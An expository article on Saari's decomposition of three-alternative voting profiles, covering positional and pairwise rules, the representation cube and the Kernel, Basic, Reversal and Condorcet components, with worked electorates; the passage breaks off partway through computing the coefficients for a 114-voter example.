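# Saari's decomposition of voting profiles and the geometry of pairwise votes

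## Ranked ballots and the rules that count them

Saari's decomposition belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a joint decision. It concerns elections in which every voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst. A majority vote is enough to decide between two alternatives, but with three or more, sensible counting rules can elect different winners from the same ballots. During the 1990s the American mathematician Donald Saari developed a method for tracing each such disagreement to particular features of the ballots. The method requires little beyond addition, an exact way to describe an electorate, and exact definitions of the rules being compared.

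### Profiles

Three alternatives A, B and C, such as candidates for an office, can be ranked in six ways without ties. ABC means A first, B second and C third. Saari's *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999) lists the rankings in the order ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC. Neighbours in this list differ by one swap of adjacent alternatives, and a ranking and its reverse are three places apart.

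A *profile* gives the number of voters who hold each ranking, in that order. The profile (20, 6, 5, 9, 14, 6) describes 60 voters:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 20 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 6 |

A profile does not record the voters' names, so a rule that works from it treats all voters alike. It also does not record how strongly anyone prefers A to B. The theory assumes that the ballots are sincere. Each voter's ranking is transitive, meaning that someone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Majority votes among these voters are not always transitive.

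### Counting by position

A *positional rule* awards points according to place on the ballot. In Saari's normalised form, a first place earns 1 point, a second place earns s points and a last place earns nothing, where s is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting s = 0 gives *plurality*, the usual vote for a single candidate. Setting s = 1 gives *antiplurality*, in which every candidate except the voter's last choice gets a point, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. The *Borda rule* uses s = 1/2, though most writers double the points to 2, 1 and 0.

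Other scales reduce to this one. Points of 6, 5 and 0 amount to s = 5/6. Points of 3, 2 and 1 give the Borda rule again, because removing one point from every place lowers every candidate's total by the same amount, one point per voter.

In the 60-voter profile, A has 26 first places and 11 second places, B has 20 and 29, and C has 14 and 20. With 1 point for a first place and s for a second, their scores are 26 + 11s, 20 + 29s and 14 + 20s. Under plurality (s = 0), A wins with 26 to B's 20 and C's 14. B ties A at s = 1/3 and leads for every larger value, by 69 to 63 under the Borda rule (with points of 2, 1 and 0) and by 49 to 37 under antiplurality. C comes last for every value of s. So the winner depends on how much a second place is worth compared with a first, which the ballots do not determine. Laplace and other mathematicians began a two-century controversy when they asked which weights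 are best, according to *Voting paradoxes*, an Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry adapted from an article by Saari.

### Counting pair by pair

*Pairwise majority voting* counts, for each pair of alternatives X and Y, how many voters rank X above Y and how many rank Y above X, regardless of where they rank the remaining alternative. In the profile above, A beats B by 31:29, A beats C by 32:28, and B beats C by 40:20. Saari uses these three tallies as an illustration, and the 60 ballots in the table are one of many sets of ballots that produce them.

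The *pairwise margin* of X against Y, written x_XY, is X's votes minus Y's, divided by the number of voters so that electorates of different sizes can be compared. Here x_AB is 2/60, x_BC is 20/60 and x_CA is −4/60, which is negative because C loses to A. A margin of 1 means that every voter prefers X to Y, and a margin of 0 means a tie.

A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other in pairwise votes, and a *Condorcet loser* is one that loses to every other. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner and C is the Condorcet loser, so the pairwise votes rank the alternatives ABC, while the Borda rule ranks them BAC.

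Some electorates have neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser. If three voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the profile is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. These majorities form a *majority cycle*, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Positional rules produce a complete tie, since every alternative has one first place, one second place and one last place.

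Two further rules start from the pairwise votes but use different amounts of that information. The *Copeland rule*, from 1951, gives an alternative one point for each pairwise contest it wins and half a point for each tie, and ranks the alternatives by their totals. Sports leagues often rank teams in a similar way. The *Kemeny rule*, from 1959, scores every possible ranking by the number of pairs on which it contradicts a voter, summed over all voters, and selects the ranking with the lowest total. In *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, Felsenthal (2010) surveyed 17 procedures for electing a single candidate and judged these two the most desirable.

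On the 60 ballots, the Copeland rule gives A two points, B one and C none. Under the Kemeny rule, the ranking ABC contradicts the 29 voters who put B above A, the 28 who put C above A and the 20 who put C above B, for a total of 77. The ranking BAC contradicts 31, 28 and 20 voters on the same three pairs, for a total of 79, and the other four rankings have higher totals. Both rules therefore return ABC, which ranks the Condorcet winner first.

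When the pairwise majorities form a ranking without ties, the Copeland and Kemeny rules both return that ranking. They differ when the majorities among three alternatives form a cycle, so that each alternative wins once and loses once. The Copeland rule then declares a three-way tie, whereas the Kemeny rule, in the short form that Saari gives for three alternatives, reverses the closest of the three pairwise results to produce a ranking.

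### Why Borda scores are sums of pairwise votes

The Borda rule is a positional rule, but it is also a way of adding up pairwise votes. One ballot is enough to prove this. Take a voter with the ranking ABC and let her vote in all three pairwise contests:

| Contest | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0 | – |
| A against C | 1 | – | 0 |
| B against C | – | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 0 |

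A voter who ranks A first, B second and C third casts two pairwise votes for A, one for B and none for C, which match the Borda points on her ballot. The same holds for the other five rankings, because renaming the candidates turns any ranking into any other. A candidate's total Borda score therefore equals the total number of votes that candidate receives in pairwise contests.

The three pairwise tallies above are enough to compute the Borda scores. A has 31 votes against B and 32 against C, for a total of 63. B has 29 against A and 40 against C, for a total of 69. C has 28 against A and 20 against B, for a total of 48. The same method works for any number of candidates n, because a candidate ranked jth on a ballot is above n − j others, so she gets that voter's support in n − j contests and earns n − j Borda points.

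Saari credits the identity "probably" to Borda, who did prove it in *On elections by ballot*, a memoir that the French Academy of Sciences printed in 1784. For three candidates, Borda awarded 3, 2 and 1 points. If a candidate has y first places, x second places and z last places among E voters, her score is 3y + 2x + z. Since y + x + z = E, that equals 2y + x + E, and E is the same for every candidate, so only 2y + x matters. Each first place brings her two votes in the pairwise contests and each second place brings one, so her pairwise total is also 2y + x. Borda regarded the ranked ballot and the series of pairwise contests as two forms of the same election. He recommended the ballot because the number of contests grows quickly with the number of candidates.

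Theorists still use the identity. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) uses a centered Borda score, which adds up a candidate's vote margins against each rival, counting losses as negative, instead of the votes she receives. In the example, A is 2 votes ahead of B and 4 ahead of C, so A scores 2 + 4 = 6. B scores −2 + 20 = 18, and C scores −4 − 20 = −24. These scores sum to zero and rank the candidates B, A, C, as do their ordinary scores of 69, 63 and 48. A centered score of zero corresponds to the average ordinary score, here 60.

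A Condorcet winner receives more than half the votes in each of her contests, so her Borda score is above that average and she cannot finish last. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser is below average and cannot finish first. Within those limits, the Borda rule can still disagree with the majority, as it does in the example. A wins both of her contests narrowly, while B loses to A by two votes and beats C by twenty. B finishes ahead of A because the Borda rule counts the size of each victory, which the Copeland rule ignores.

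No other positional rule has this link to pairwise votes. A second electorate, (14, 7, 10, 3, 15, 11), also has 60 voters and the same pairwise tallies as the first, 31:29, 32:28 and 40:20. But it gives 21 first places to A, 26 to B and 13 to C, so B wins the plurality vote, which A won in the first electorate. For general s, A's score is 26 + 11s in the first electorate and 21 + 21s in the second, and these are equal only when s = 1/2. The pairwise tallies alone determine the Borda scores but not the plurality winner. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) states the general result that the Borda rule is the only positional method whose outcomes depend on the pairwise votes alone.

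### From two rival rules to the causes of disagreement

Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, both members of the Academy of Sciences in Paris, proposed the rules that carry their names, usually dated to 1770 for Borda and 1785 for Condorcet. The 1770 date rests on a footnote in Borda's memoir that mentions a presentation at the Academy on 16 June of that year. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reports that no historian has found an archival trace of that earlier text. The Academy's minutes show that on 14 July 1784 Condorcet announced a book on majority decisions, and that Borda read his memoir a week later, evidently to claim priority. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's publications, placed the memoir in the volume for 1781, then in press. His own *Essai* followed in 1785.

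The two men had the same objection to plurality voting. A plurality ballot records only a voter's first choice, so a candidate who would lose a head-to-head vote against every rival can still win. Condorcet wrote, "The method used in ordinary elections is defective" (translated by Barnett in *The French Connection*, 2021). Both wanted voters to rank all the candidates.

Borda and Condorcet disagreed about how to count ranked ballots. Borda added up points, while Condorcet compared candidates in pairs by majority vote and held that a candidate who beats all the others should be elected. Condorcet's approach reflected a different idea of what an election is for. He saw voters as fallible judges of which choice would best serve the common good, and he used probability theory to look for the procedure most likely to get the answer right. He granted that Borda's rule was simple but objected that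 it too could contradict the majority, and he constructed an electorate to prove it. Brian finds no evidence of a scientific discussion between the two men.

The theory of voting has been repeatedly forgotten and rediscovered. Barnett cites the political scientist Iain McLean, who counts four separate discoveries, beginning with the medieval writers Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa and ending with the economist Kenneth Arrow in the mid-twentieth century. After Arrow, theorists collected many paradoxes. Fishburn (1974), for example, described elections in which a Condorcet winner trails some other candidate under every positional rule that values higher places more. His computer simulations suggested that the more extreme cases would hardly ever arise in practice. Felsenthal's later survey lists fourteen paradoxes.

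Saari's first contribution was to identify which combinations of rankings a profile can produce. With three alternatives, a profile determines a ranking for each of the three pairs and for the full field. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry reports that, for almost every choice of positional weights, any combination of these four rankings, however incoherent, results from some profile of consistent voters. The Borda rule is an exception because its ranking is tied to the pairwise votes. For instance, it can never rank a Condorcet loser first, while every other positional rule can. The possible conflicts increase with more alternatives. Saari calculated that a single profile over ten candidates can generate more than 84 million different rankings as the positional weights vary.

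A complete list shows that a paradox can happen but doesn't explain why. One response was to give up on explaining it, and Saari quotes the political scientist William Riker's view that the choice of a positional method "is subjective". Saari instead asked which part of a profile makes two rules disagree about it. With an answer, a theorist could build every electorate that shows a given paradox, where earlier writers had relied on isolated examples. She could also identify what causes the conflict in an existing electorate, such as Borda's or Condorcet's own. The 1999 paper answers the question for three alternatives, and *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes* (Saari 2000) extends the theory to any number.

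Saari also concluded from this explanation that the Condorcet winner, which most of the field had treated as the standard for judging other rules, is seriously flawed, and that conflicts between Borda and Condorcet count in Borda's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* entry lists Saari and the philosopher Michael Dummett as advocates of the Borda winner, puts Mathias Risse and Steven Brams on Condorcet's side, and describes the dispute as unsettled.

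## The cube of pairwise votes among three alternatives

An electorate's three pairwise margins can be treated as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The point's position determines whether the majorities form a ranking or a cycle, so the space shows all the possible outcomes at once.

### From ballots to points

The outcome of the three pairwise votes is a point (x_AB, x_BC, x_CA), with one axis for each pair of alternatives. The last coordinate is C's margin against A, so the pairs form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Every margin lies between −1 and 1, so the outcomes lie in a cube whose centre, (0, 0, 0), represents three tied votes.

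Unanimous electorates occupy corners of the cube. If every voter holds the ranking ABC, then A takes all the votes against B, B takes all the votes against C, and C takes none against A, so the outcome is (1, 1, −1). The other five rankings have corners of their own:

| Ranking | x_AB | x_BC | x_CA | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| CAB | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
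| CBA | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| BCA | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BAC | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Each row differs from the next in one coordinate, as does the last row from the first, so the six corners form a closed ring along the edges of the cube. The cube's other two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), lie on opposite sides of the ring. A voter at (1, 1, 1) would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a voter at (−1, −1, −1) would hold the reverse cycle, so no voter with a consistent ranking can be at either corner.

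A divided electorate lies at the average of its voters' corners. Each voter adds 1 or −1 to each margin, and dividing the totals by the number of voters gives the mean. Zwicker's *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin* (2004) describes this as an election in which people vote for points in space and the outcome is the mean of those points.

The profile (20, 6, 5, 9, 14, 6) of 60 voters lies at the point (2/60, 20/60, −4/60). The second electorate of 60, which has the same pairwise tallies, lies at the same point. A profile for three alternatives has six numbers and a point has only three, so many electorates share each point.

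### Which points an electorate can reach

The averages of six corners do not fill the cube. In the table, the coordinates of every ranking sum to 1 or to −1, and an average of such numbers must lie between those two values. Every electorate of consistent voters therefore satisfies

−1 ≤ x_AB + x_BC + x_CA ≤ 1.

The sum of the three margins equals the share of voters who hold ABC, BCA or CAB minus the share who hold ACB, CBA or BAC. Among the 60 voters, these groups number 39 and 21, a difference of 18, which matches the sum of the margins in votes, 2 + 20 − 4.

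Conversely, every point of the cube that satisfies the inequality is an average of the six ranking corners. These points form the part of the cube between the planes where the coordinates sum to 1 and to −1. This part could have a new corner only where one of the planes crosses an edge of the cube partway along. But the coordinate sum changes by 2 along each edge, so the sums at its ends are 3 and 1, 1 and −1, or −1 and −3, and neither plane crosses an edge between its ends. This part's only corners are therefore the six rankings, and every point of a convex solid with flat faces is an average of its corners.

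Saari calls this region the *representation cube*, although it is a cube with two corners cut off, leaving six corners and eight triangular faces. Every point in it with rational coordinates is the outcome of some profile, because the weights in the average can then be chosen to be rational, and multiplying them by a common denominator gives whole numbers of voters.

The number of voters limits which points of the cube can occur. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, note that the three margins, counted in votes, are all even if the number of voters is even and all odd if it is odd. Three voters can therefore never produce a pairwise tie. McGarvey proved in 1953 that, conversely, any margins that are all even or all odd come from some profile, though the electorate may have to be large. Adding one voter with the ranking ABC and another with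 CBA leaves the margins in votes unchanged but raises the number of voters, which moves the point straight towards the centre of the cube.

The inequality is the only restriction that consistent voters impose on pairwise outcomes. A person with cyclic preferences could still vote in each of the three contests, and a population with such people in it could produce any point in the cube, including all eight corners. Saari bases his criticism of majority voting on this fact.

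A majority cycle needs at least three voters, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. Their corners are (1, 1, −1), (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), which average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The coordinates of this point sum to 1, so it lies on a sliced face, at the centre of the triangle whose corners are the three rankings. No group of consistent voters can come closer to the corner (1, 1, 1). Only an electorate divided equally among these three rankings has this average, because a single voter with any other ranking would bring the sum below 1.

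The inequality also limits how decisive a cycle can be. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three margins are positive and sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3. A margin of 1/3 corresponds to two-thirds of the votes, so at least one majority in the cycle contains no more than two-thirds of the voters.

### Eight cones, six of them rankings

A *cone* is a set of points that contains every positive multiple of each of its members, so it consists of rays from the origin. The signs of the three margins divide space into eight regions, one for each pattern of pluses and minuses. Each region is a cone because multiplying a point by a positive number changes the size of the margins but not the winners. Each cone contains one corner of the cube, and the part of the cone inside the cube is a smaller cube with sides of length 1.

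Six of the sign patterns are the majority outcomes of the six rankings. For example, (+, +, −) means that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, which is the ranking ABC. The cones for these six patterns make up the *transitive region*. The other two patterns, (+, +, +) and (−, −, −), are the cycles. Slicing the corners off the cube removes much of the two cyclic cones, but Klamler (2010) shows in *Geometry of Voting* that the representation cube still reaches into both, which is why consistent voters can produce cycles.

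On the walls between cones, where a margin is zero, the pairwise results may form neither a cycle nor a ranking with ties. At (0, 0, 1/3), for example, A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. This point lies on the boundaries of one cyclic cone and three transitive cones.

With n alternatives there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with two possible winners, so the signs of the margins define 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 cones. A ranking fixes the winner of every pair, and two different rankings disagree on at least one pair, so exactly n! of the cones are transitive. For n = 3, 6 of the 8 cones are transitive, but from n = 4 on, the transitive cones are a minority. According to *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* (Saari and Merlin, 2000), the possible election outcomes reach into the interior of every cone for every n, so any combination of pairwise winners can occur.

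### What happens when two electorates merge

Each cone is closed under addition: if two points belong to the same cone, so does their sum, because adding two positive numbers gives a positive number and adding two negative numbers gives a negative one. The transitive region as a whole lacks this property. The points (2, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2) represent the rankings ABC and CBA, but

(2, 2, −1) + (−1, −1, 2) = (1, 1, 1),

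which is a cycle with equal margins. Saari uses this pair of outcomes in *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* to show that transitive outcomes do not form a linear space. A linear space would contain the sum of any two of its points.

Dividing by 3 brings both points into the representation cube, at (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and six voters are enough to produce each one:

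| Electorate | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC | A:B | B:C | C:A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5:1 | 5:1 | 2:4 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2:4 | 2:4 | 5:1 |
| Merged | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7:5 | 7:5 | 7:5 |

Suppose two districts have six voters each. The majority ranking is ABC in the first district and CBA in the second, so each has a clear winner. When the districts are combined, the pairwise majorities among the twelve voters can form a cycle, with each vote decided 7 to 5.

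When two electorates merge, the merged point lies on the segment between their points, closer to that of the larger electorate. Here the electorates are equal in size, so the merged point is the midpoint, (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). A segment between two points of one cone stays in that cone, so two electorates with the same majority ranking keep it when they merge. A segment between different transitive cones may pass through a cyclic cone.

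Merging two groups of voters cannot produce a cycle when their majority rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. If the rankings are ABC and ACB, A beats both of the others in each group, so A remains the Condorcet winner after the merger. If they are ABC and BAC, C still loses to both of the others. Rankings that differ by two or three swaps, such as ABC and CAB or ABC and CBA, can merge into a cycle if the margins have suitable sizes.

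When one of two electorates has a cycle, merging them can elect an alternative that neither chose. Suppose a committee votes by an *agenda*: A runs against B, and the winner runs against C. Five members hold the profile (2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0). A beats B by 3:2, and C then beats A by 3:2, so C wins. Three other members hold (0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1). B beats A by 3:0, and C then beats B by 2:1, so C wins. If all eight vote together, B beats A by 5:3 and then beats C by 5:3, so B wins. Saari mentions this hazard of agendas for subcommittees that reunite.

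The property that fails here is called *reinforcement*, which requires that if two electorates choose the same winner, their union chooses that winner too. If the same alternative wins every pairwise vote in both groups, its margins are positive in both and therefore in the sum, so a failure requires an electorate without a Condorcet winner. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one must still elect someone when there is none, and that choice can lead it to violate reinforcement. In 1978 Young and Levenglick proved, using 13 voters, that no such rule satisfies reinforcement. Brandt and colleagues found the smallest number of voters for which this holds with a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a list of logical conditions. With three candidates, every such rule violates reinforcement once there are eight voters. With at most seven, some versions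 of the maximin rule, which elects the candidate whose worst margin is highest, satisfy it.

### The transitivity plane

The transitive region contains a flat surface on which addition causes no trouble. It consists of the outcomes whose margins add up, so that A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C:

x_AB + x_BC = x_AC.

Since x_AC = −x_CA, the condition is the same as x_AB + x_BC + x_CA = 0, the equation of a plane through the centre of the cube. This *transitivity plane* is parallel to the two sliced faces and midway between them.

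A sum of two points whose coordinates total zero also has coordinates that total zero, so the plane is closed under addition, and any multiple of a point in it, positive or negative, stays in it as well. It also avoids cycles. Three positive numbers cannot sum to zero, nor can three negative ones, so the plane touches the cyclic cones only at the origin. It does meet all six transitive cones, as these points show:

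| ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −2) | (2, −1, −1) | (1, −2, 1) | (−1, −1, 2) | (−2, 1, 1) | (−1, 2, −1) |

These six directions lie 60 degrees apart, in the order of the list, so the cones cut the plane into six equal wedges. Opposite wedges hold opposite rankings. Ties are harmless, because if A and B tie, then x_AB = 0 and the equation makes their margins over C equal.

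A point is also on the plane if its margins are differences between scores, one score for each alternative, which is how Singh and Davidov (2024) write such margins in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. For example, subtracting the scores 2/60, 6/60 and −8/60 for A, B and C in pairs gives the point (−4/60, 14/60, −10/60). Statisticians who rank sports teams or products from paired comparisons usually assume such scores. A majority cycle rules them out, because no numbers can satisfy A > B > C > A. Many consistent majority rankings rule them out too. If A beats B by 20 points and B beats C by 20 points, the scores would require A to beat C by 40, but the actual margin may be different.

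Electorates whose outcomes lie in the plane are easy to construct. If half the voters hold ABC and half hold ACB, everyone prefers A to the others while B and C tie, so the outcome is (1, 0, −1). The same construction gives (−1, 1, 0) for B and (0, −1, 1) for C. Saari and Merlin define the plane, for any number of alternatives, by combining outcomes like these, in which one alternative wins unanimously and the rest tie. With three alternatives, these three points and their opposites are the corners of the hexagon in which the plane cuts the representation cube.

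### Splitting a point in two

The line through (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) is perpendicular to the transitivity plane. It is the *cyclic axis*, and all three margins are equal along it. Any outcome q therefore splits into a part in the plane and a part along the axis:

q = q_T + t(1, 1, 1).

Subtracting t from each of the three coordinates of q makes them sum to zero, so t is one third of their original sum. Because the plane and the axis are perpendicular, q_T is the point of the plane nearest to q, and the split is unique.

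For the 60 voters, the coordinates sum to 18/60, so t = 6/60, and

(2/60, 20/60, −4/60) = (−4/60, 14/60, −10/60) + 6/60 (1, 1, 1).

The outcome q has the signs (+, +, −), which give the ranking ABC, but q_T has the signs (−, +, −), which give BAC. The cyclic part adds 6/60 to A's margin over B, which turns a narrow defeat into a narrow victory. BAC is also the Borda ranking, because the cyclic part adds t to each alternative's margin in one contest and subtracts t in the other, so it cancels out of the Borda scores.

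Moving the point parallel to the axis changes t but keeps q_T fixed. The ranking is BAC when t is between −14/60 and 4/60, and ABC when t is between 4/60 and 10/60. Above 10/60, C beats A and the majorities form a cycle. Below −14/60, they form the reverse cycle. The line leaves the representation cube at t = 20/60 and t = −20/60, because t is one third of the sum of the point's coordinates, and that sum must lie between −1 and 1.

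An outcome can thus contain a cyclic part without being a cycle. Singh and Davidov illustrate the difference with a family of outcomes which, in the coordinates used here, is a(1, 1, −2) + b(1, 1, 1), where a and b are not negative. The first part represents the ranking ABC and the second a cycle. The margins add up exactly only if b = 0. While b is less than a/2, A's margin over C is still the largest. From a/2 up to 2a, it is no longer the largest, but the majority ranking is still ABC. At b = 2a, A and C tie, and beyond that point the outcome is a cycle. Saari describes a transitive outcome off the plane as an additive one "lightly contaminated with cyclic terms".

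The tolerance depends on the direction of the cycle. With a = 1/10 and no cyclic part, the outcome is (1/10, 1/10, −2/10). A positive t must exceed 2/10 to create a cycle, because it has to reverse the widest margin, A's over C. A negative t creates the opposite cycle as soon as it falls below −1/10, because it then reverses both A's victory over B and B's victory over C.

Where does the cyclic part come from, if every voter has a consistent ranking? The split applies to a single ballot as well as to an electorate. For a voter with the ranking ABC it gives

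(1, 1, −1) = (2/3, 2/3, −4/3) + 1/3 (1, 1, 1).

The coordinate −4/3 lies outside the cube, so the additive part of a ballot is not a possible election result. The coordinates of each ranking sum to 1 or −1, so the cyclic part of a ballot is 1/3 in each coordinate for ABC, BCA and CAB, and −1/3 for ACB, CBA and BAC. This is too small to change the sign of any coordinate of the additive part, so the ballot's pairwise preferences contain no cycle.

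Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, reached this conclusion with a method electrical engineers use for circuits. He treated the candidates as junctions and the vote margins as currents in the wires between them. The current splits into two components. One circulates around the loop with equal strength in every wire, and the other depends only on the differences between Borda scores. In his words, each vote "consists of a cycle hidden by a mask". Adding the ballots may cancel the masks while reinforcing the cycles.

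The two districts of six voters show this. The first outcome, (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), splits into the additive part (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and a cyclic part with t = 1/3. The second, (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), lies in the transitivity plane, so its t is zero. The additive parts are exact opposites and cancel when the districts merge. The first district's cyclic part is halved because the merged electorate is twice as large, which leaves a cycle at (1/6, 1/6, 1/6).

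Saari showed that the Basic part of a profile moves the outcome within the transitivity plane, and the Condorcet part moves it along the cyclic axis. Together, the two parts determine the pairwise votes represented in the cube, but not the plurality results, which cannot be inferred from pairwise votes.

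## One electorate, three winners: the four parts of a profile

Saari's decomposition covers all six numbers in a profile, including the half of their content that the representation cube omits. It splits any profile into four parts, each of which affects some voting rules but not others. A good example is Saari's electorate of 114 voters, in which three well-known rules elect three different candidates.

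### Three rules, three winners

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 33 | 0 | 25 | 17 | 14 | 25 |

C wins the plurality vote with 25 + 17 = 42 first places. B has 14 + 25 = 39 and A has 33.

A is the Condorcet winner. Voters with the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB prefer A to B, so A beats B by 33 + 0 + 25 = 58 votes to 56. Voters with ABC, ACB and BAC prefer A to C, so A also beats C by 58 to 56. B beats C by 72 to 42.

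B wins under the Borda rule. The pairwise votes add up to 56 + 72 = 128 points for B, 58 + 58 = 116 for A and 56 + 42 = 98 for C.

No positional rule elects A. A and B have 50 second places each, and B has six more first places, so B stays six points ahead of A whatever a second place is worth. C leads under plurality but has only 14 second places, so B overtakes her once a second place is worth more than 1/12 of a point.

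### Vectors that shift voters

The decomposition adds and subtracts blocks of voters. A *profile differential* is the difference between two profiles with equal numbers of voters. If one voter changes her ballot from CBA to ABC, the differential is (1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0). The entries of a differential sum to zero, and a negative entry means that a ranking loses voters. Adding the same large enough number to all six entries turns a differential into a possible electorate. Adding 2, for example, turns (1, 0, −2, 0, 1, 0) into (3, 2, 0, 2, 3, 2).

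Saari builds every profile from eight vectors, one in each column of this table:

| Ranking | K | B_A | B_B | B_C | R_A | R_B | R_C | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CBA | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| BCA | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| BAC | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

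The *Kernel* vector K has one voter for each ranking. The *Basic* vector B_A adds a voter to each ranking with A on top and removes one from each ranking with A at the bottom. The *Reversal* vector R_A removes two voters from each ranking with A in the middle and adds one to each of the other four. *Three Party Elections* (Hamblin 2006), a set of interactive teaching examples, describes its effect as splitting two second places for a candidate into a first place and a last place. The *Condorcet* vector C3 adds a voter to each ranking in the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB and removes one from each of the other three. The C stands for Condorcet, not candidate C, and the 3 is the number of alternatives.

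The three Basic vectors sum to zero, and so do the three Reversal vectors. Any two vectors in a set therefore determine the third, so each set spans a plane. The lines through K and C3 add one dimension each, for a total of 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, the dimension of the space of profiles.

The four subspaces are also *orthogonal*, which means that multiplying matching entries of two vectors from different subspaces and adding the products gives zero. Opposite rankings are three rows apart in the table. Entries three rows apart are equal in K and the Reversal vectors, but have opposite signs in the Basic vectors and C3. The products therefore cancel in pairs when a vector from the first group is multiplied by one from the second. Two pairs of subspaces remain. K is orthogonal to the Reversal vectors because the entries of each Reversal vector sum to zero. B_A and C3 give 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 0,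 and the other Basic vectors work the same way.

The four subspaces are orthogonal and their dimensions add up to six, so together they fill the six-dimensional space of profiles. This proves Saari's theorem that every profile can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a Kernel part, a Basic part, a Reversal part and a Condorcet part.

### What each part does to a count

A vector's effect on any positional rule depends only on the first and second places it adds or removes for each candidate. B_A gives A two more first places and takes one from each of B and C. The second-place counts do not change, because B gains one from the ranking ABC and loses one from CBA, while C gains one from ACB and loses one from BCA. The scores of A, B and C therefore change by 2, −1 and −1 whatever the value of s, so a Basic part has the same effect on the scores under every positional rule.

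R_A also gives A two more first places, but it removes four of her second places, so her score changes by 2 − 4s. B and C each lose one first place and gain two second places, so their scores each change by −1 + 2s. All three changes contain the factor 1 − 2s, which is zero only for the Borda rule. C3 adds and removes one first place for every candidate, and does the same for second places, so it changes no positional score.

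Adding R_A doesn't change the pairwise margins, but adding C3 does. In R_A every ranking has the same entry as its reverse, so each added vote for A over B comes with an added vote for B over A. C3 adds a vote for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, and removes a vote for each opposite preference.

| Vector | Change in the scores of A, B, C | A:B | B:C | C:A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 + 2s for each | 3:3 | 3:3 | 3:3 |
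| B_A | 2, −1, −1 | 2:−2 | 0:0 | −2:2 |
| R_A | (1 − 2s) times 2, −1, −1 | 0:0 | 0:0 | 0:0 |
| C3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1:−1 | 1:−1 | 1:−1 |

B_B and R_B do the same for B, and B_C and R_C do the same for C. All these counts are sums over ballots, so the effect of a combination is the sum of the effects. A Basic part aB_A + bB_B + cB_C changes A's pairwise tally against B by 2(a − b) and B's tally against A by −2(a − b), and the other two contests follow the same pattern. The pairwise margins are proportional to the differences between a, b and c, so they lie in the transitivity plane. A Basic part therefore ranks the candidates in the order of those three numbers, both in pairwise votes and under every positional rule.

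### From a profile to its parts

Saari gives a matrix that converts a profile into the six coefficients. Multiplying each entry in a row by the number of voters with the corresponding ranking, adding the products and dividing by 6 gives one coefficient. He leaves out B_C and R_C, which the other vectors can replace.

| Coefficient of | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
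| B_A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| B_B | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| R_A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| R_B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row corresponds to a simple count. The row for B_A is A's Borda score minus C's, with points of 2, 1 and 0. Only the vector B_A changes this difference, and each copy adds 6, because A gains four points and C loses two. The row for B_B is B's Borda score minus C's. The row for R_A is C's number of second places minus A's, and the row for R_B is C's minus B's. Only the Reversal vectors make the numbers of second places unequal, and each copy changes the difference by 6. The row for C3 compares the number of voters who hold ABC, CAB or BCA with the number who hold the other three rankings, and the row for K is the total number of voters.

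For the 114 voters these counts give

- B_A: (116 − 98)/6 = 3, and B_B: (128 − 98)/6 = 5
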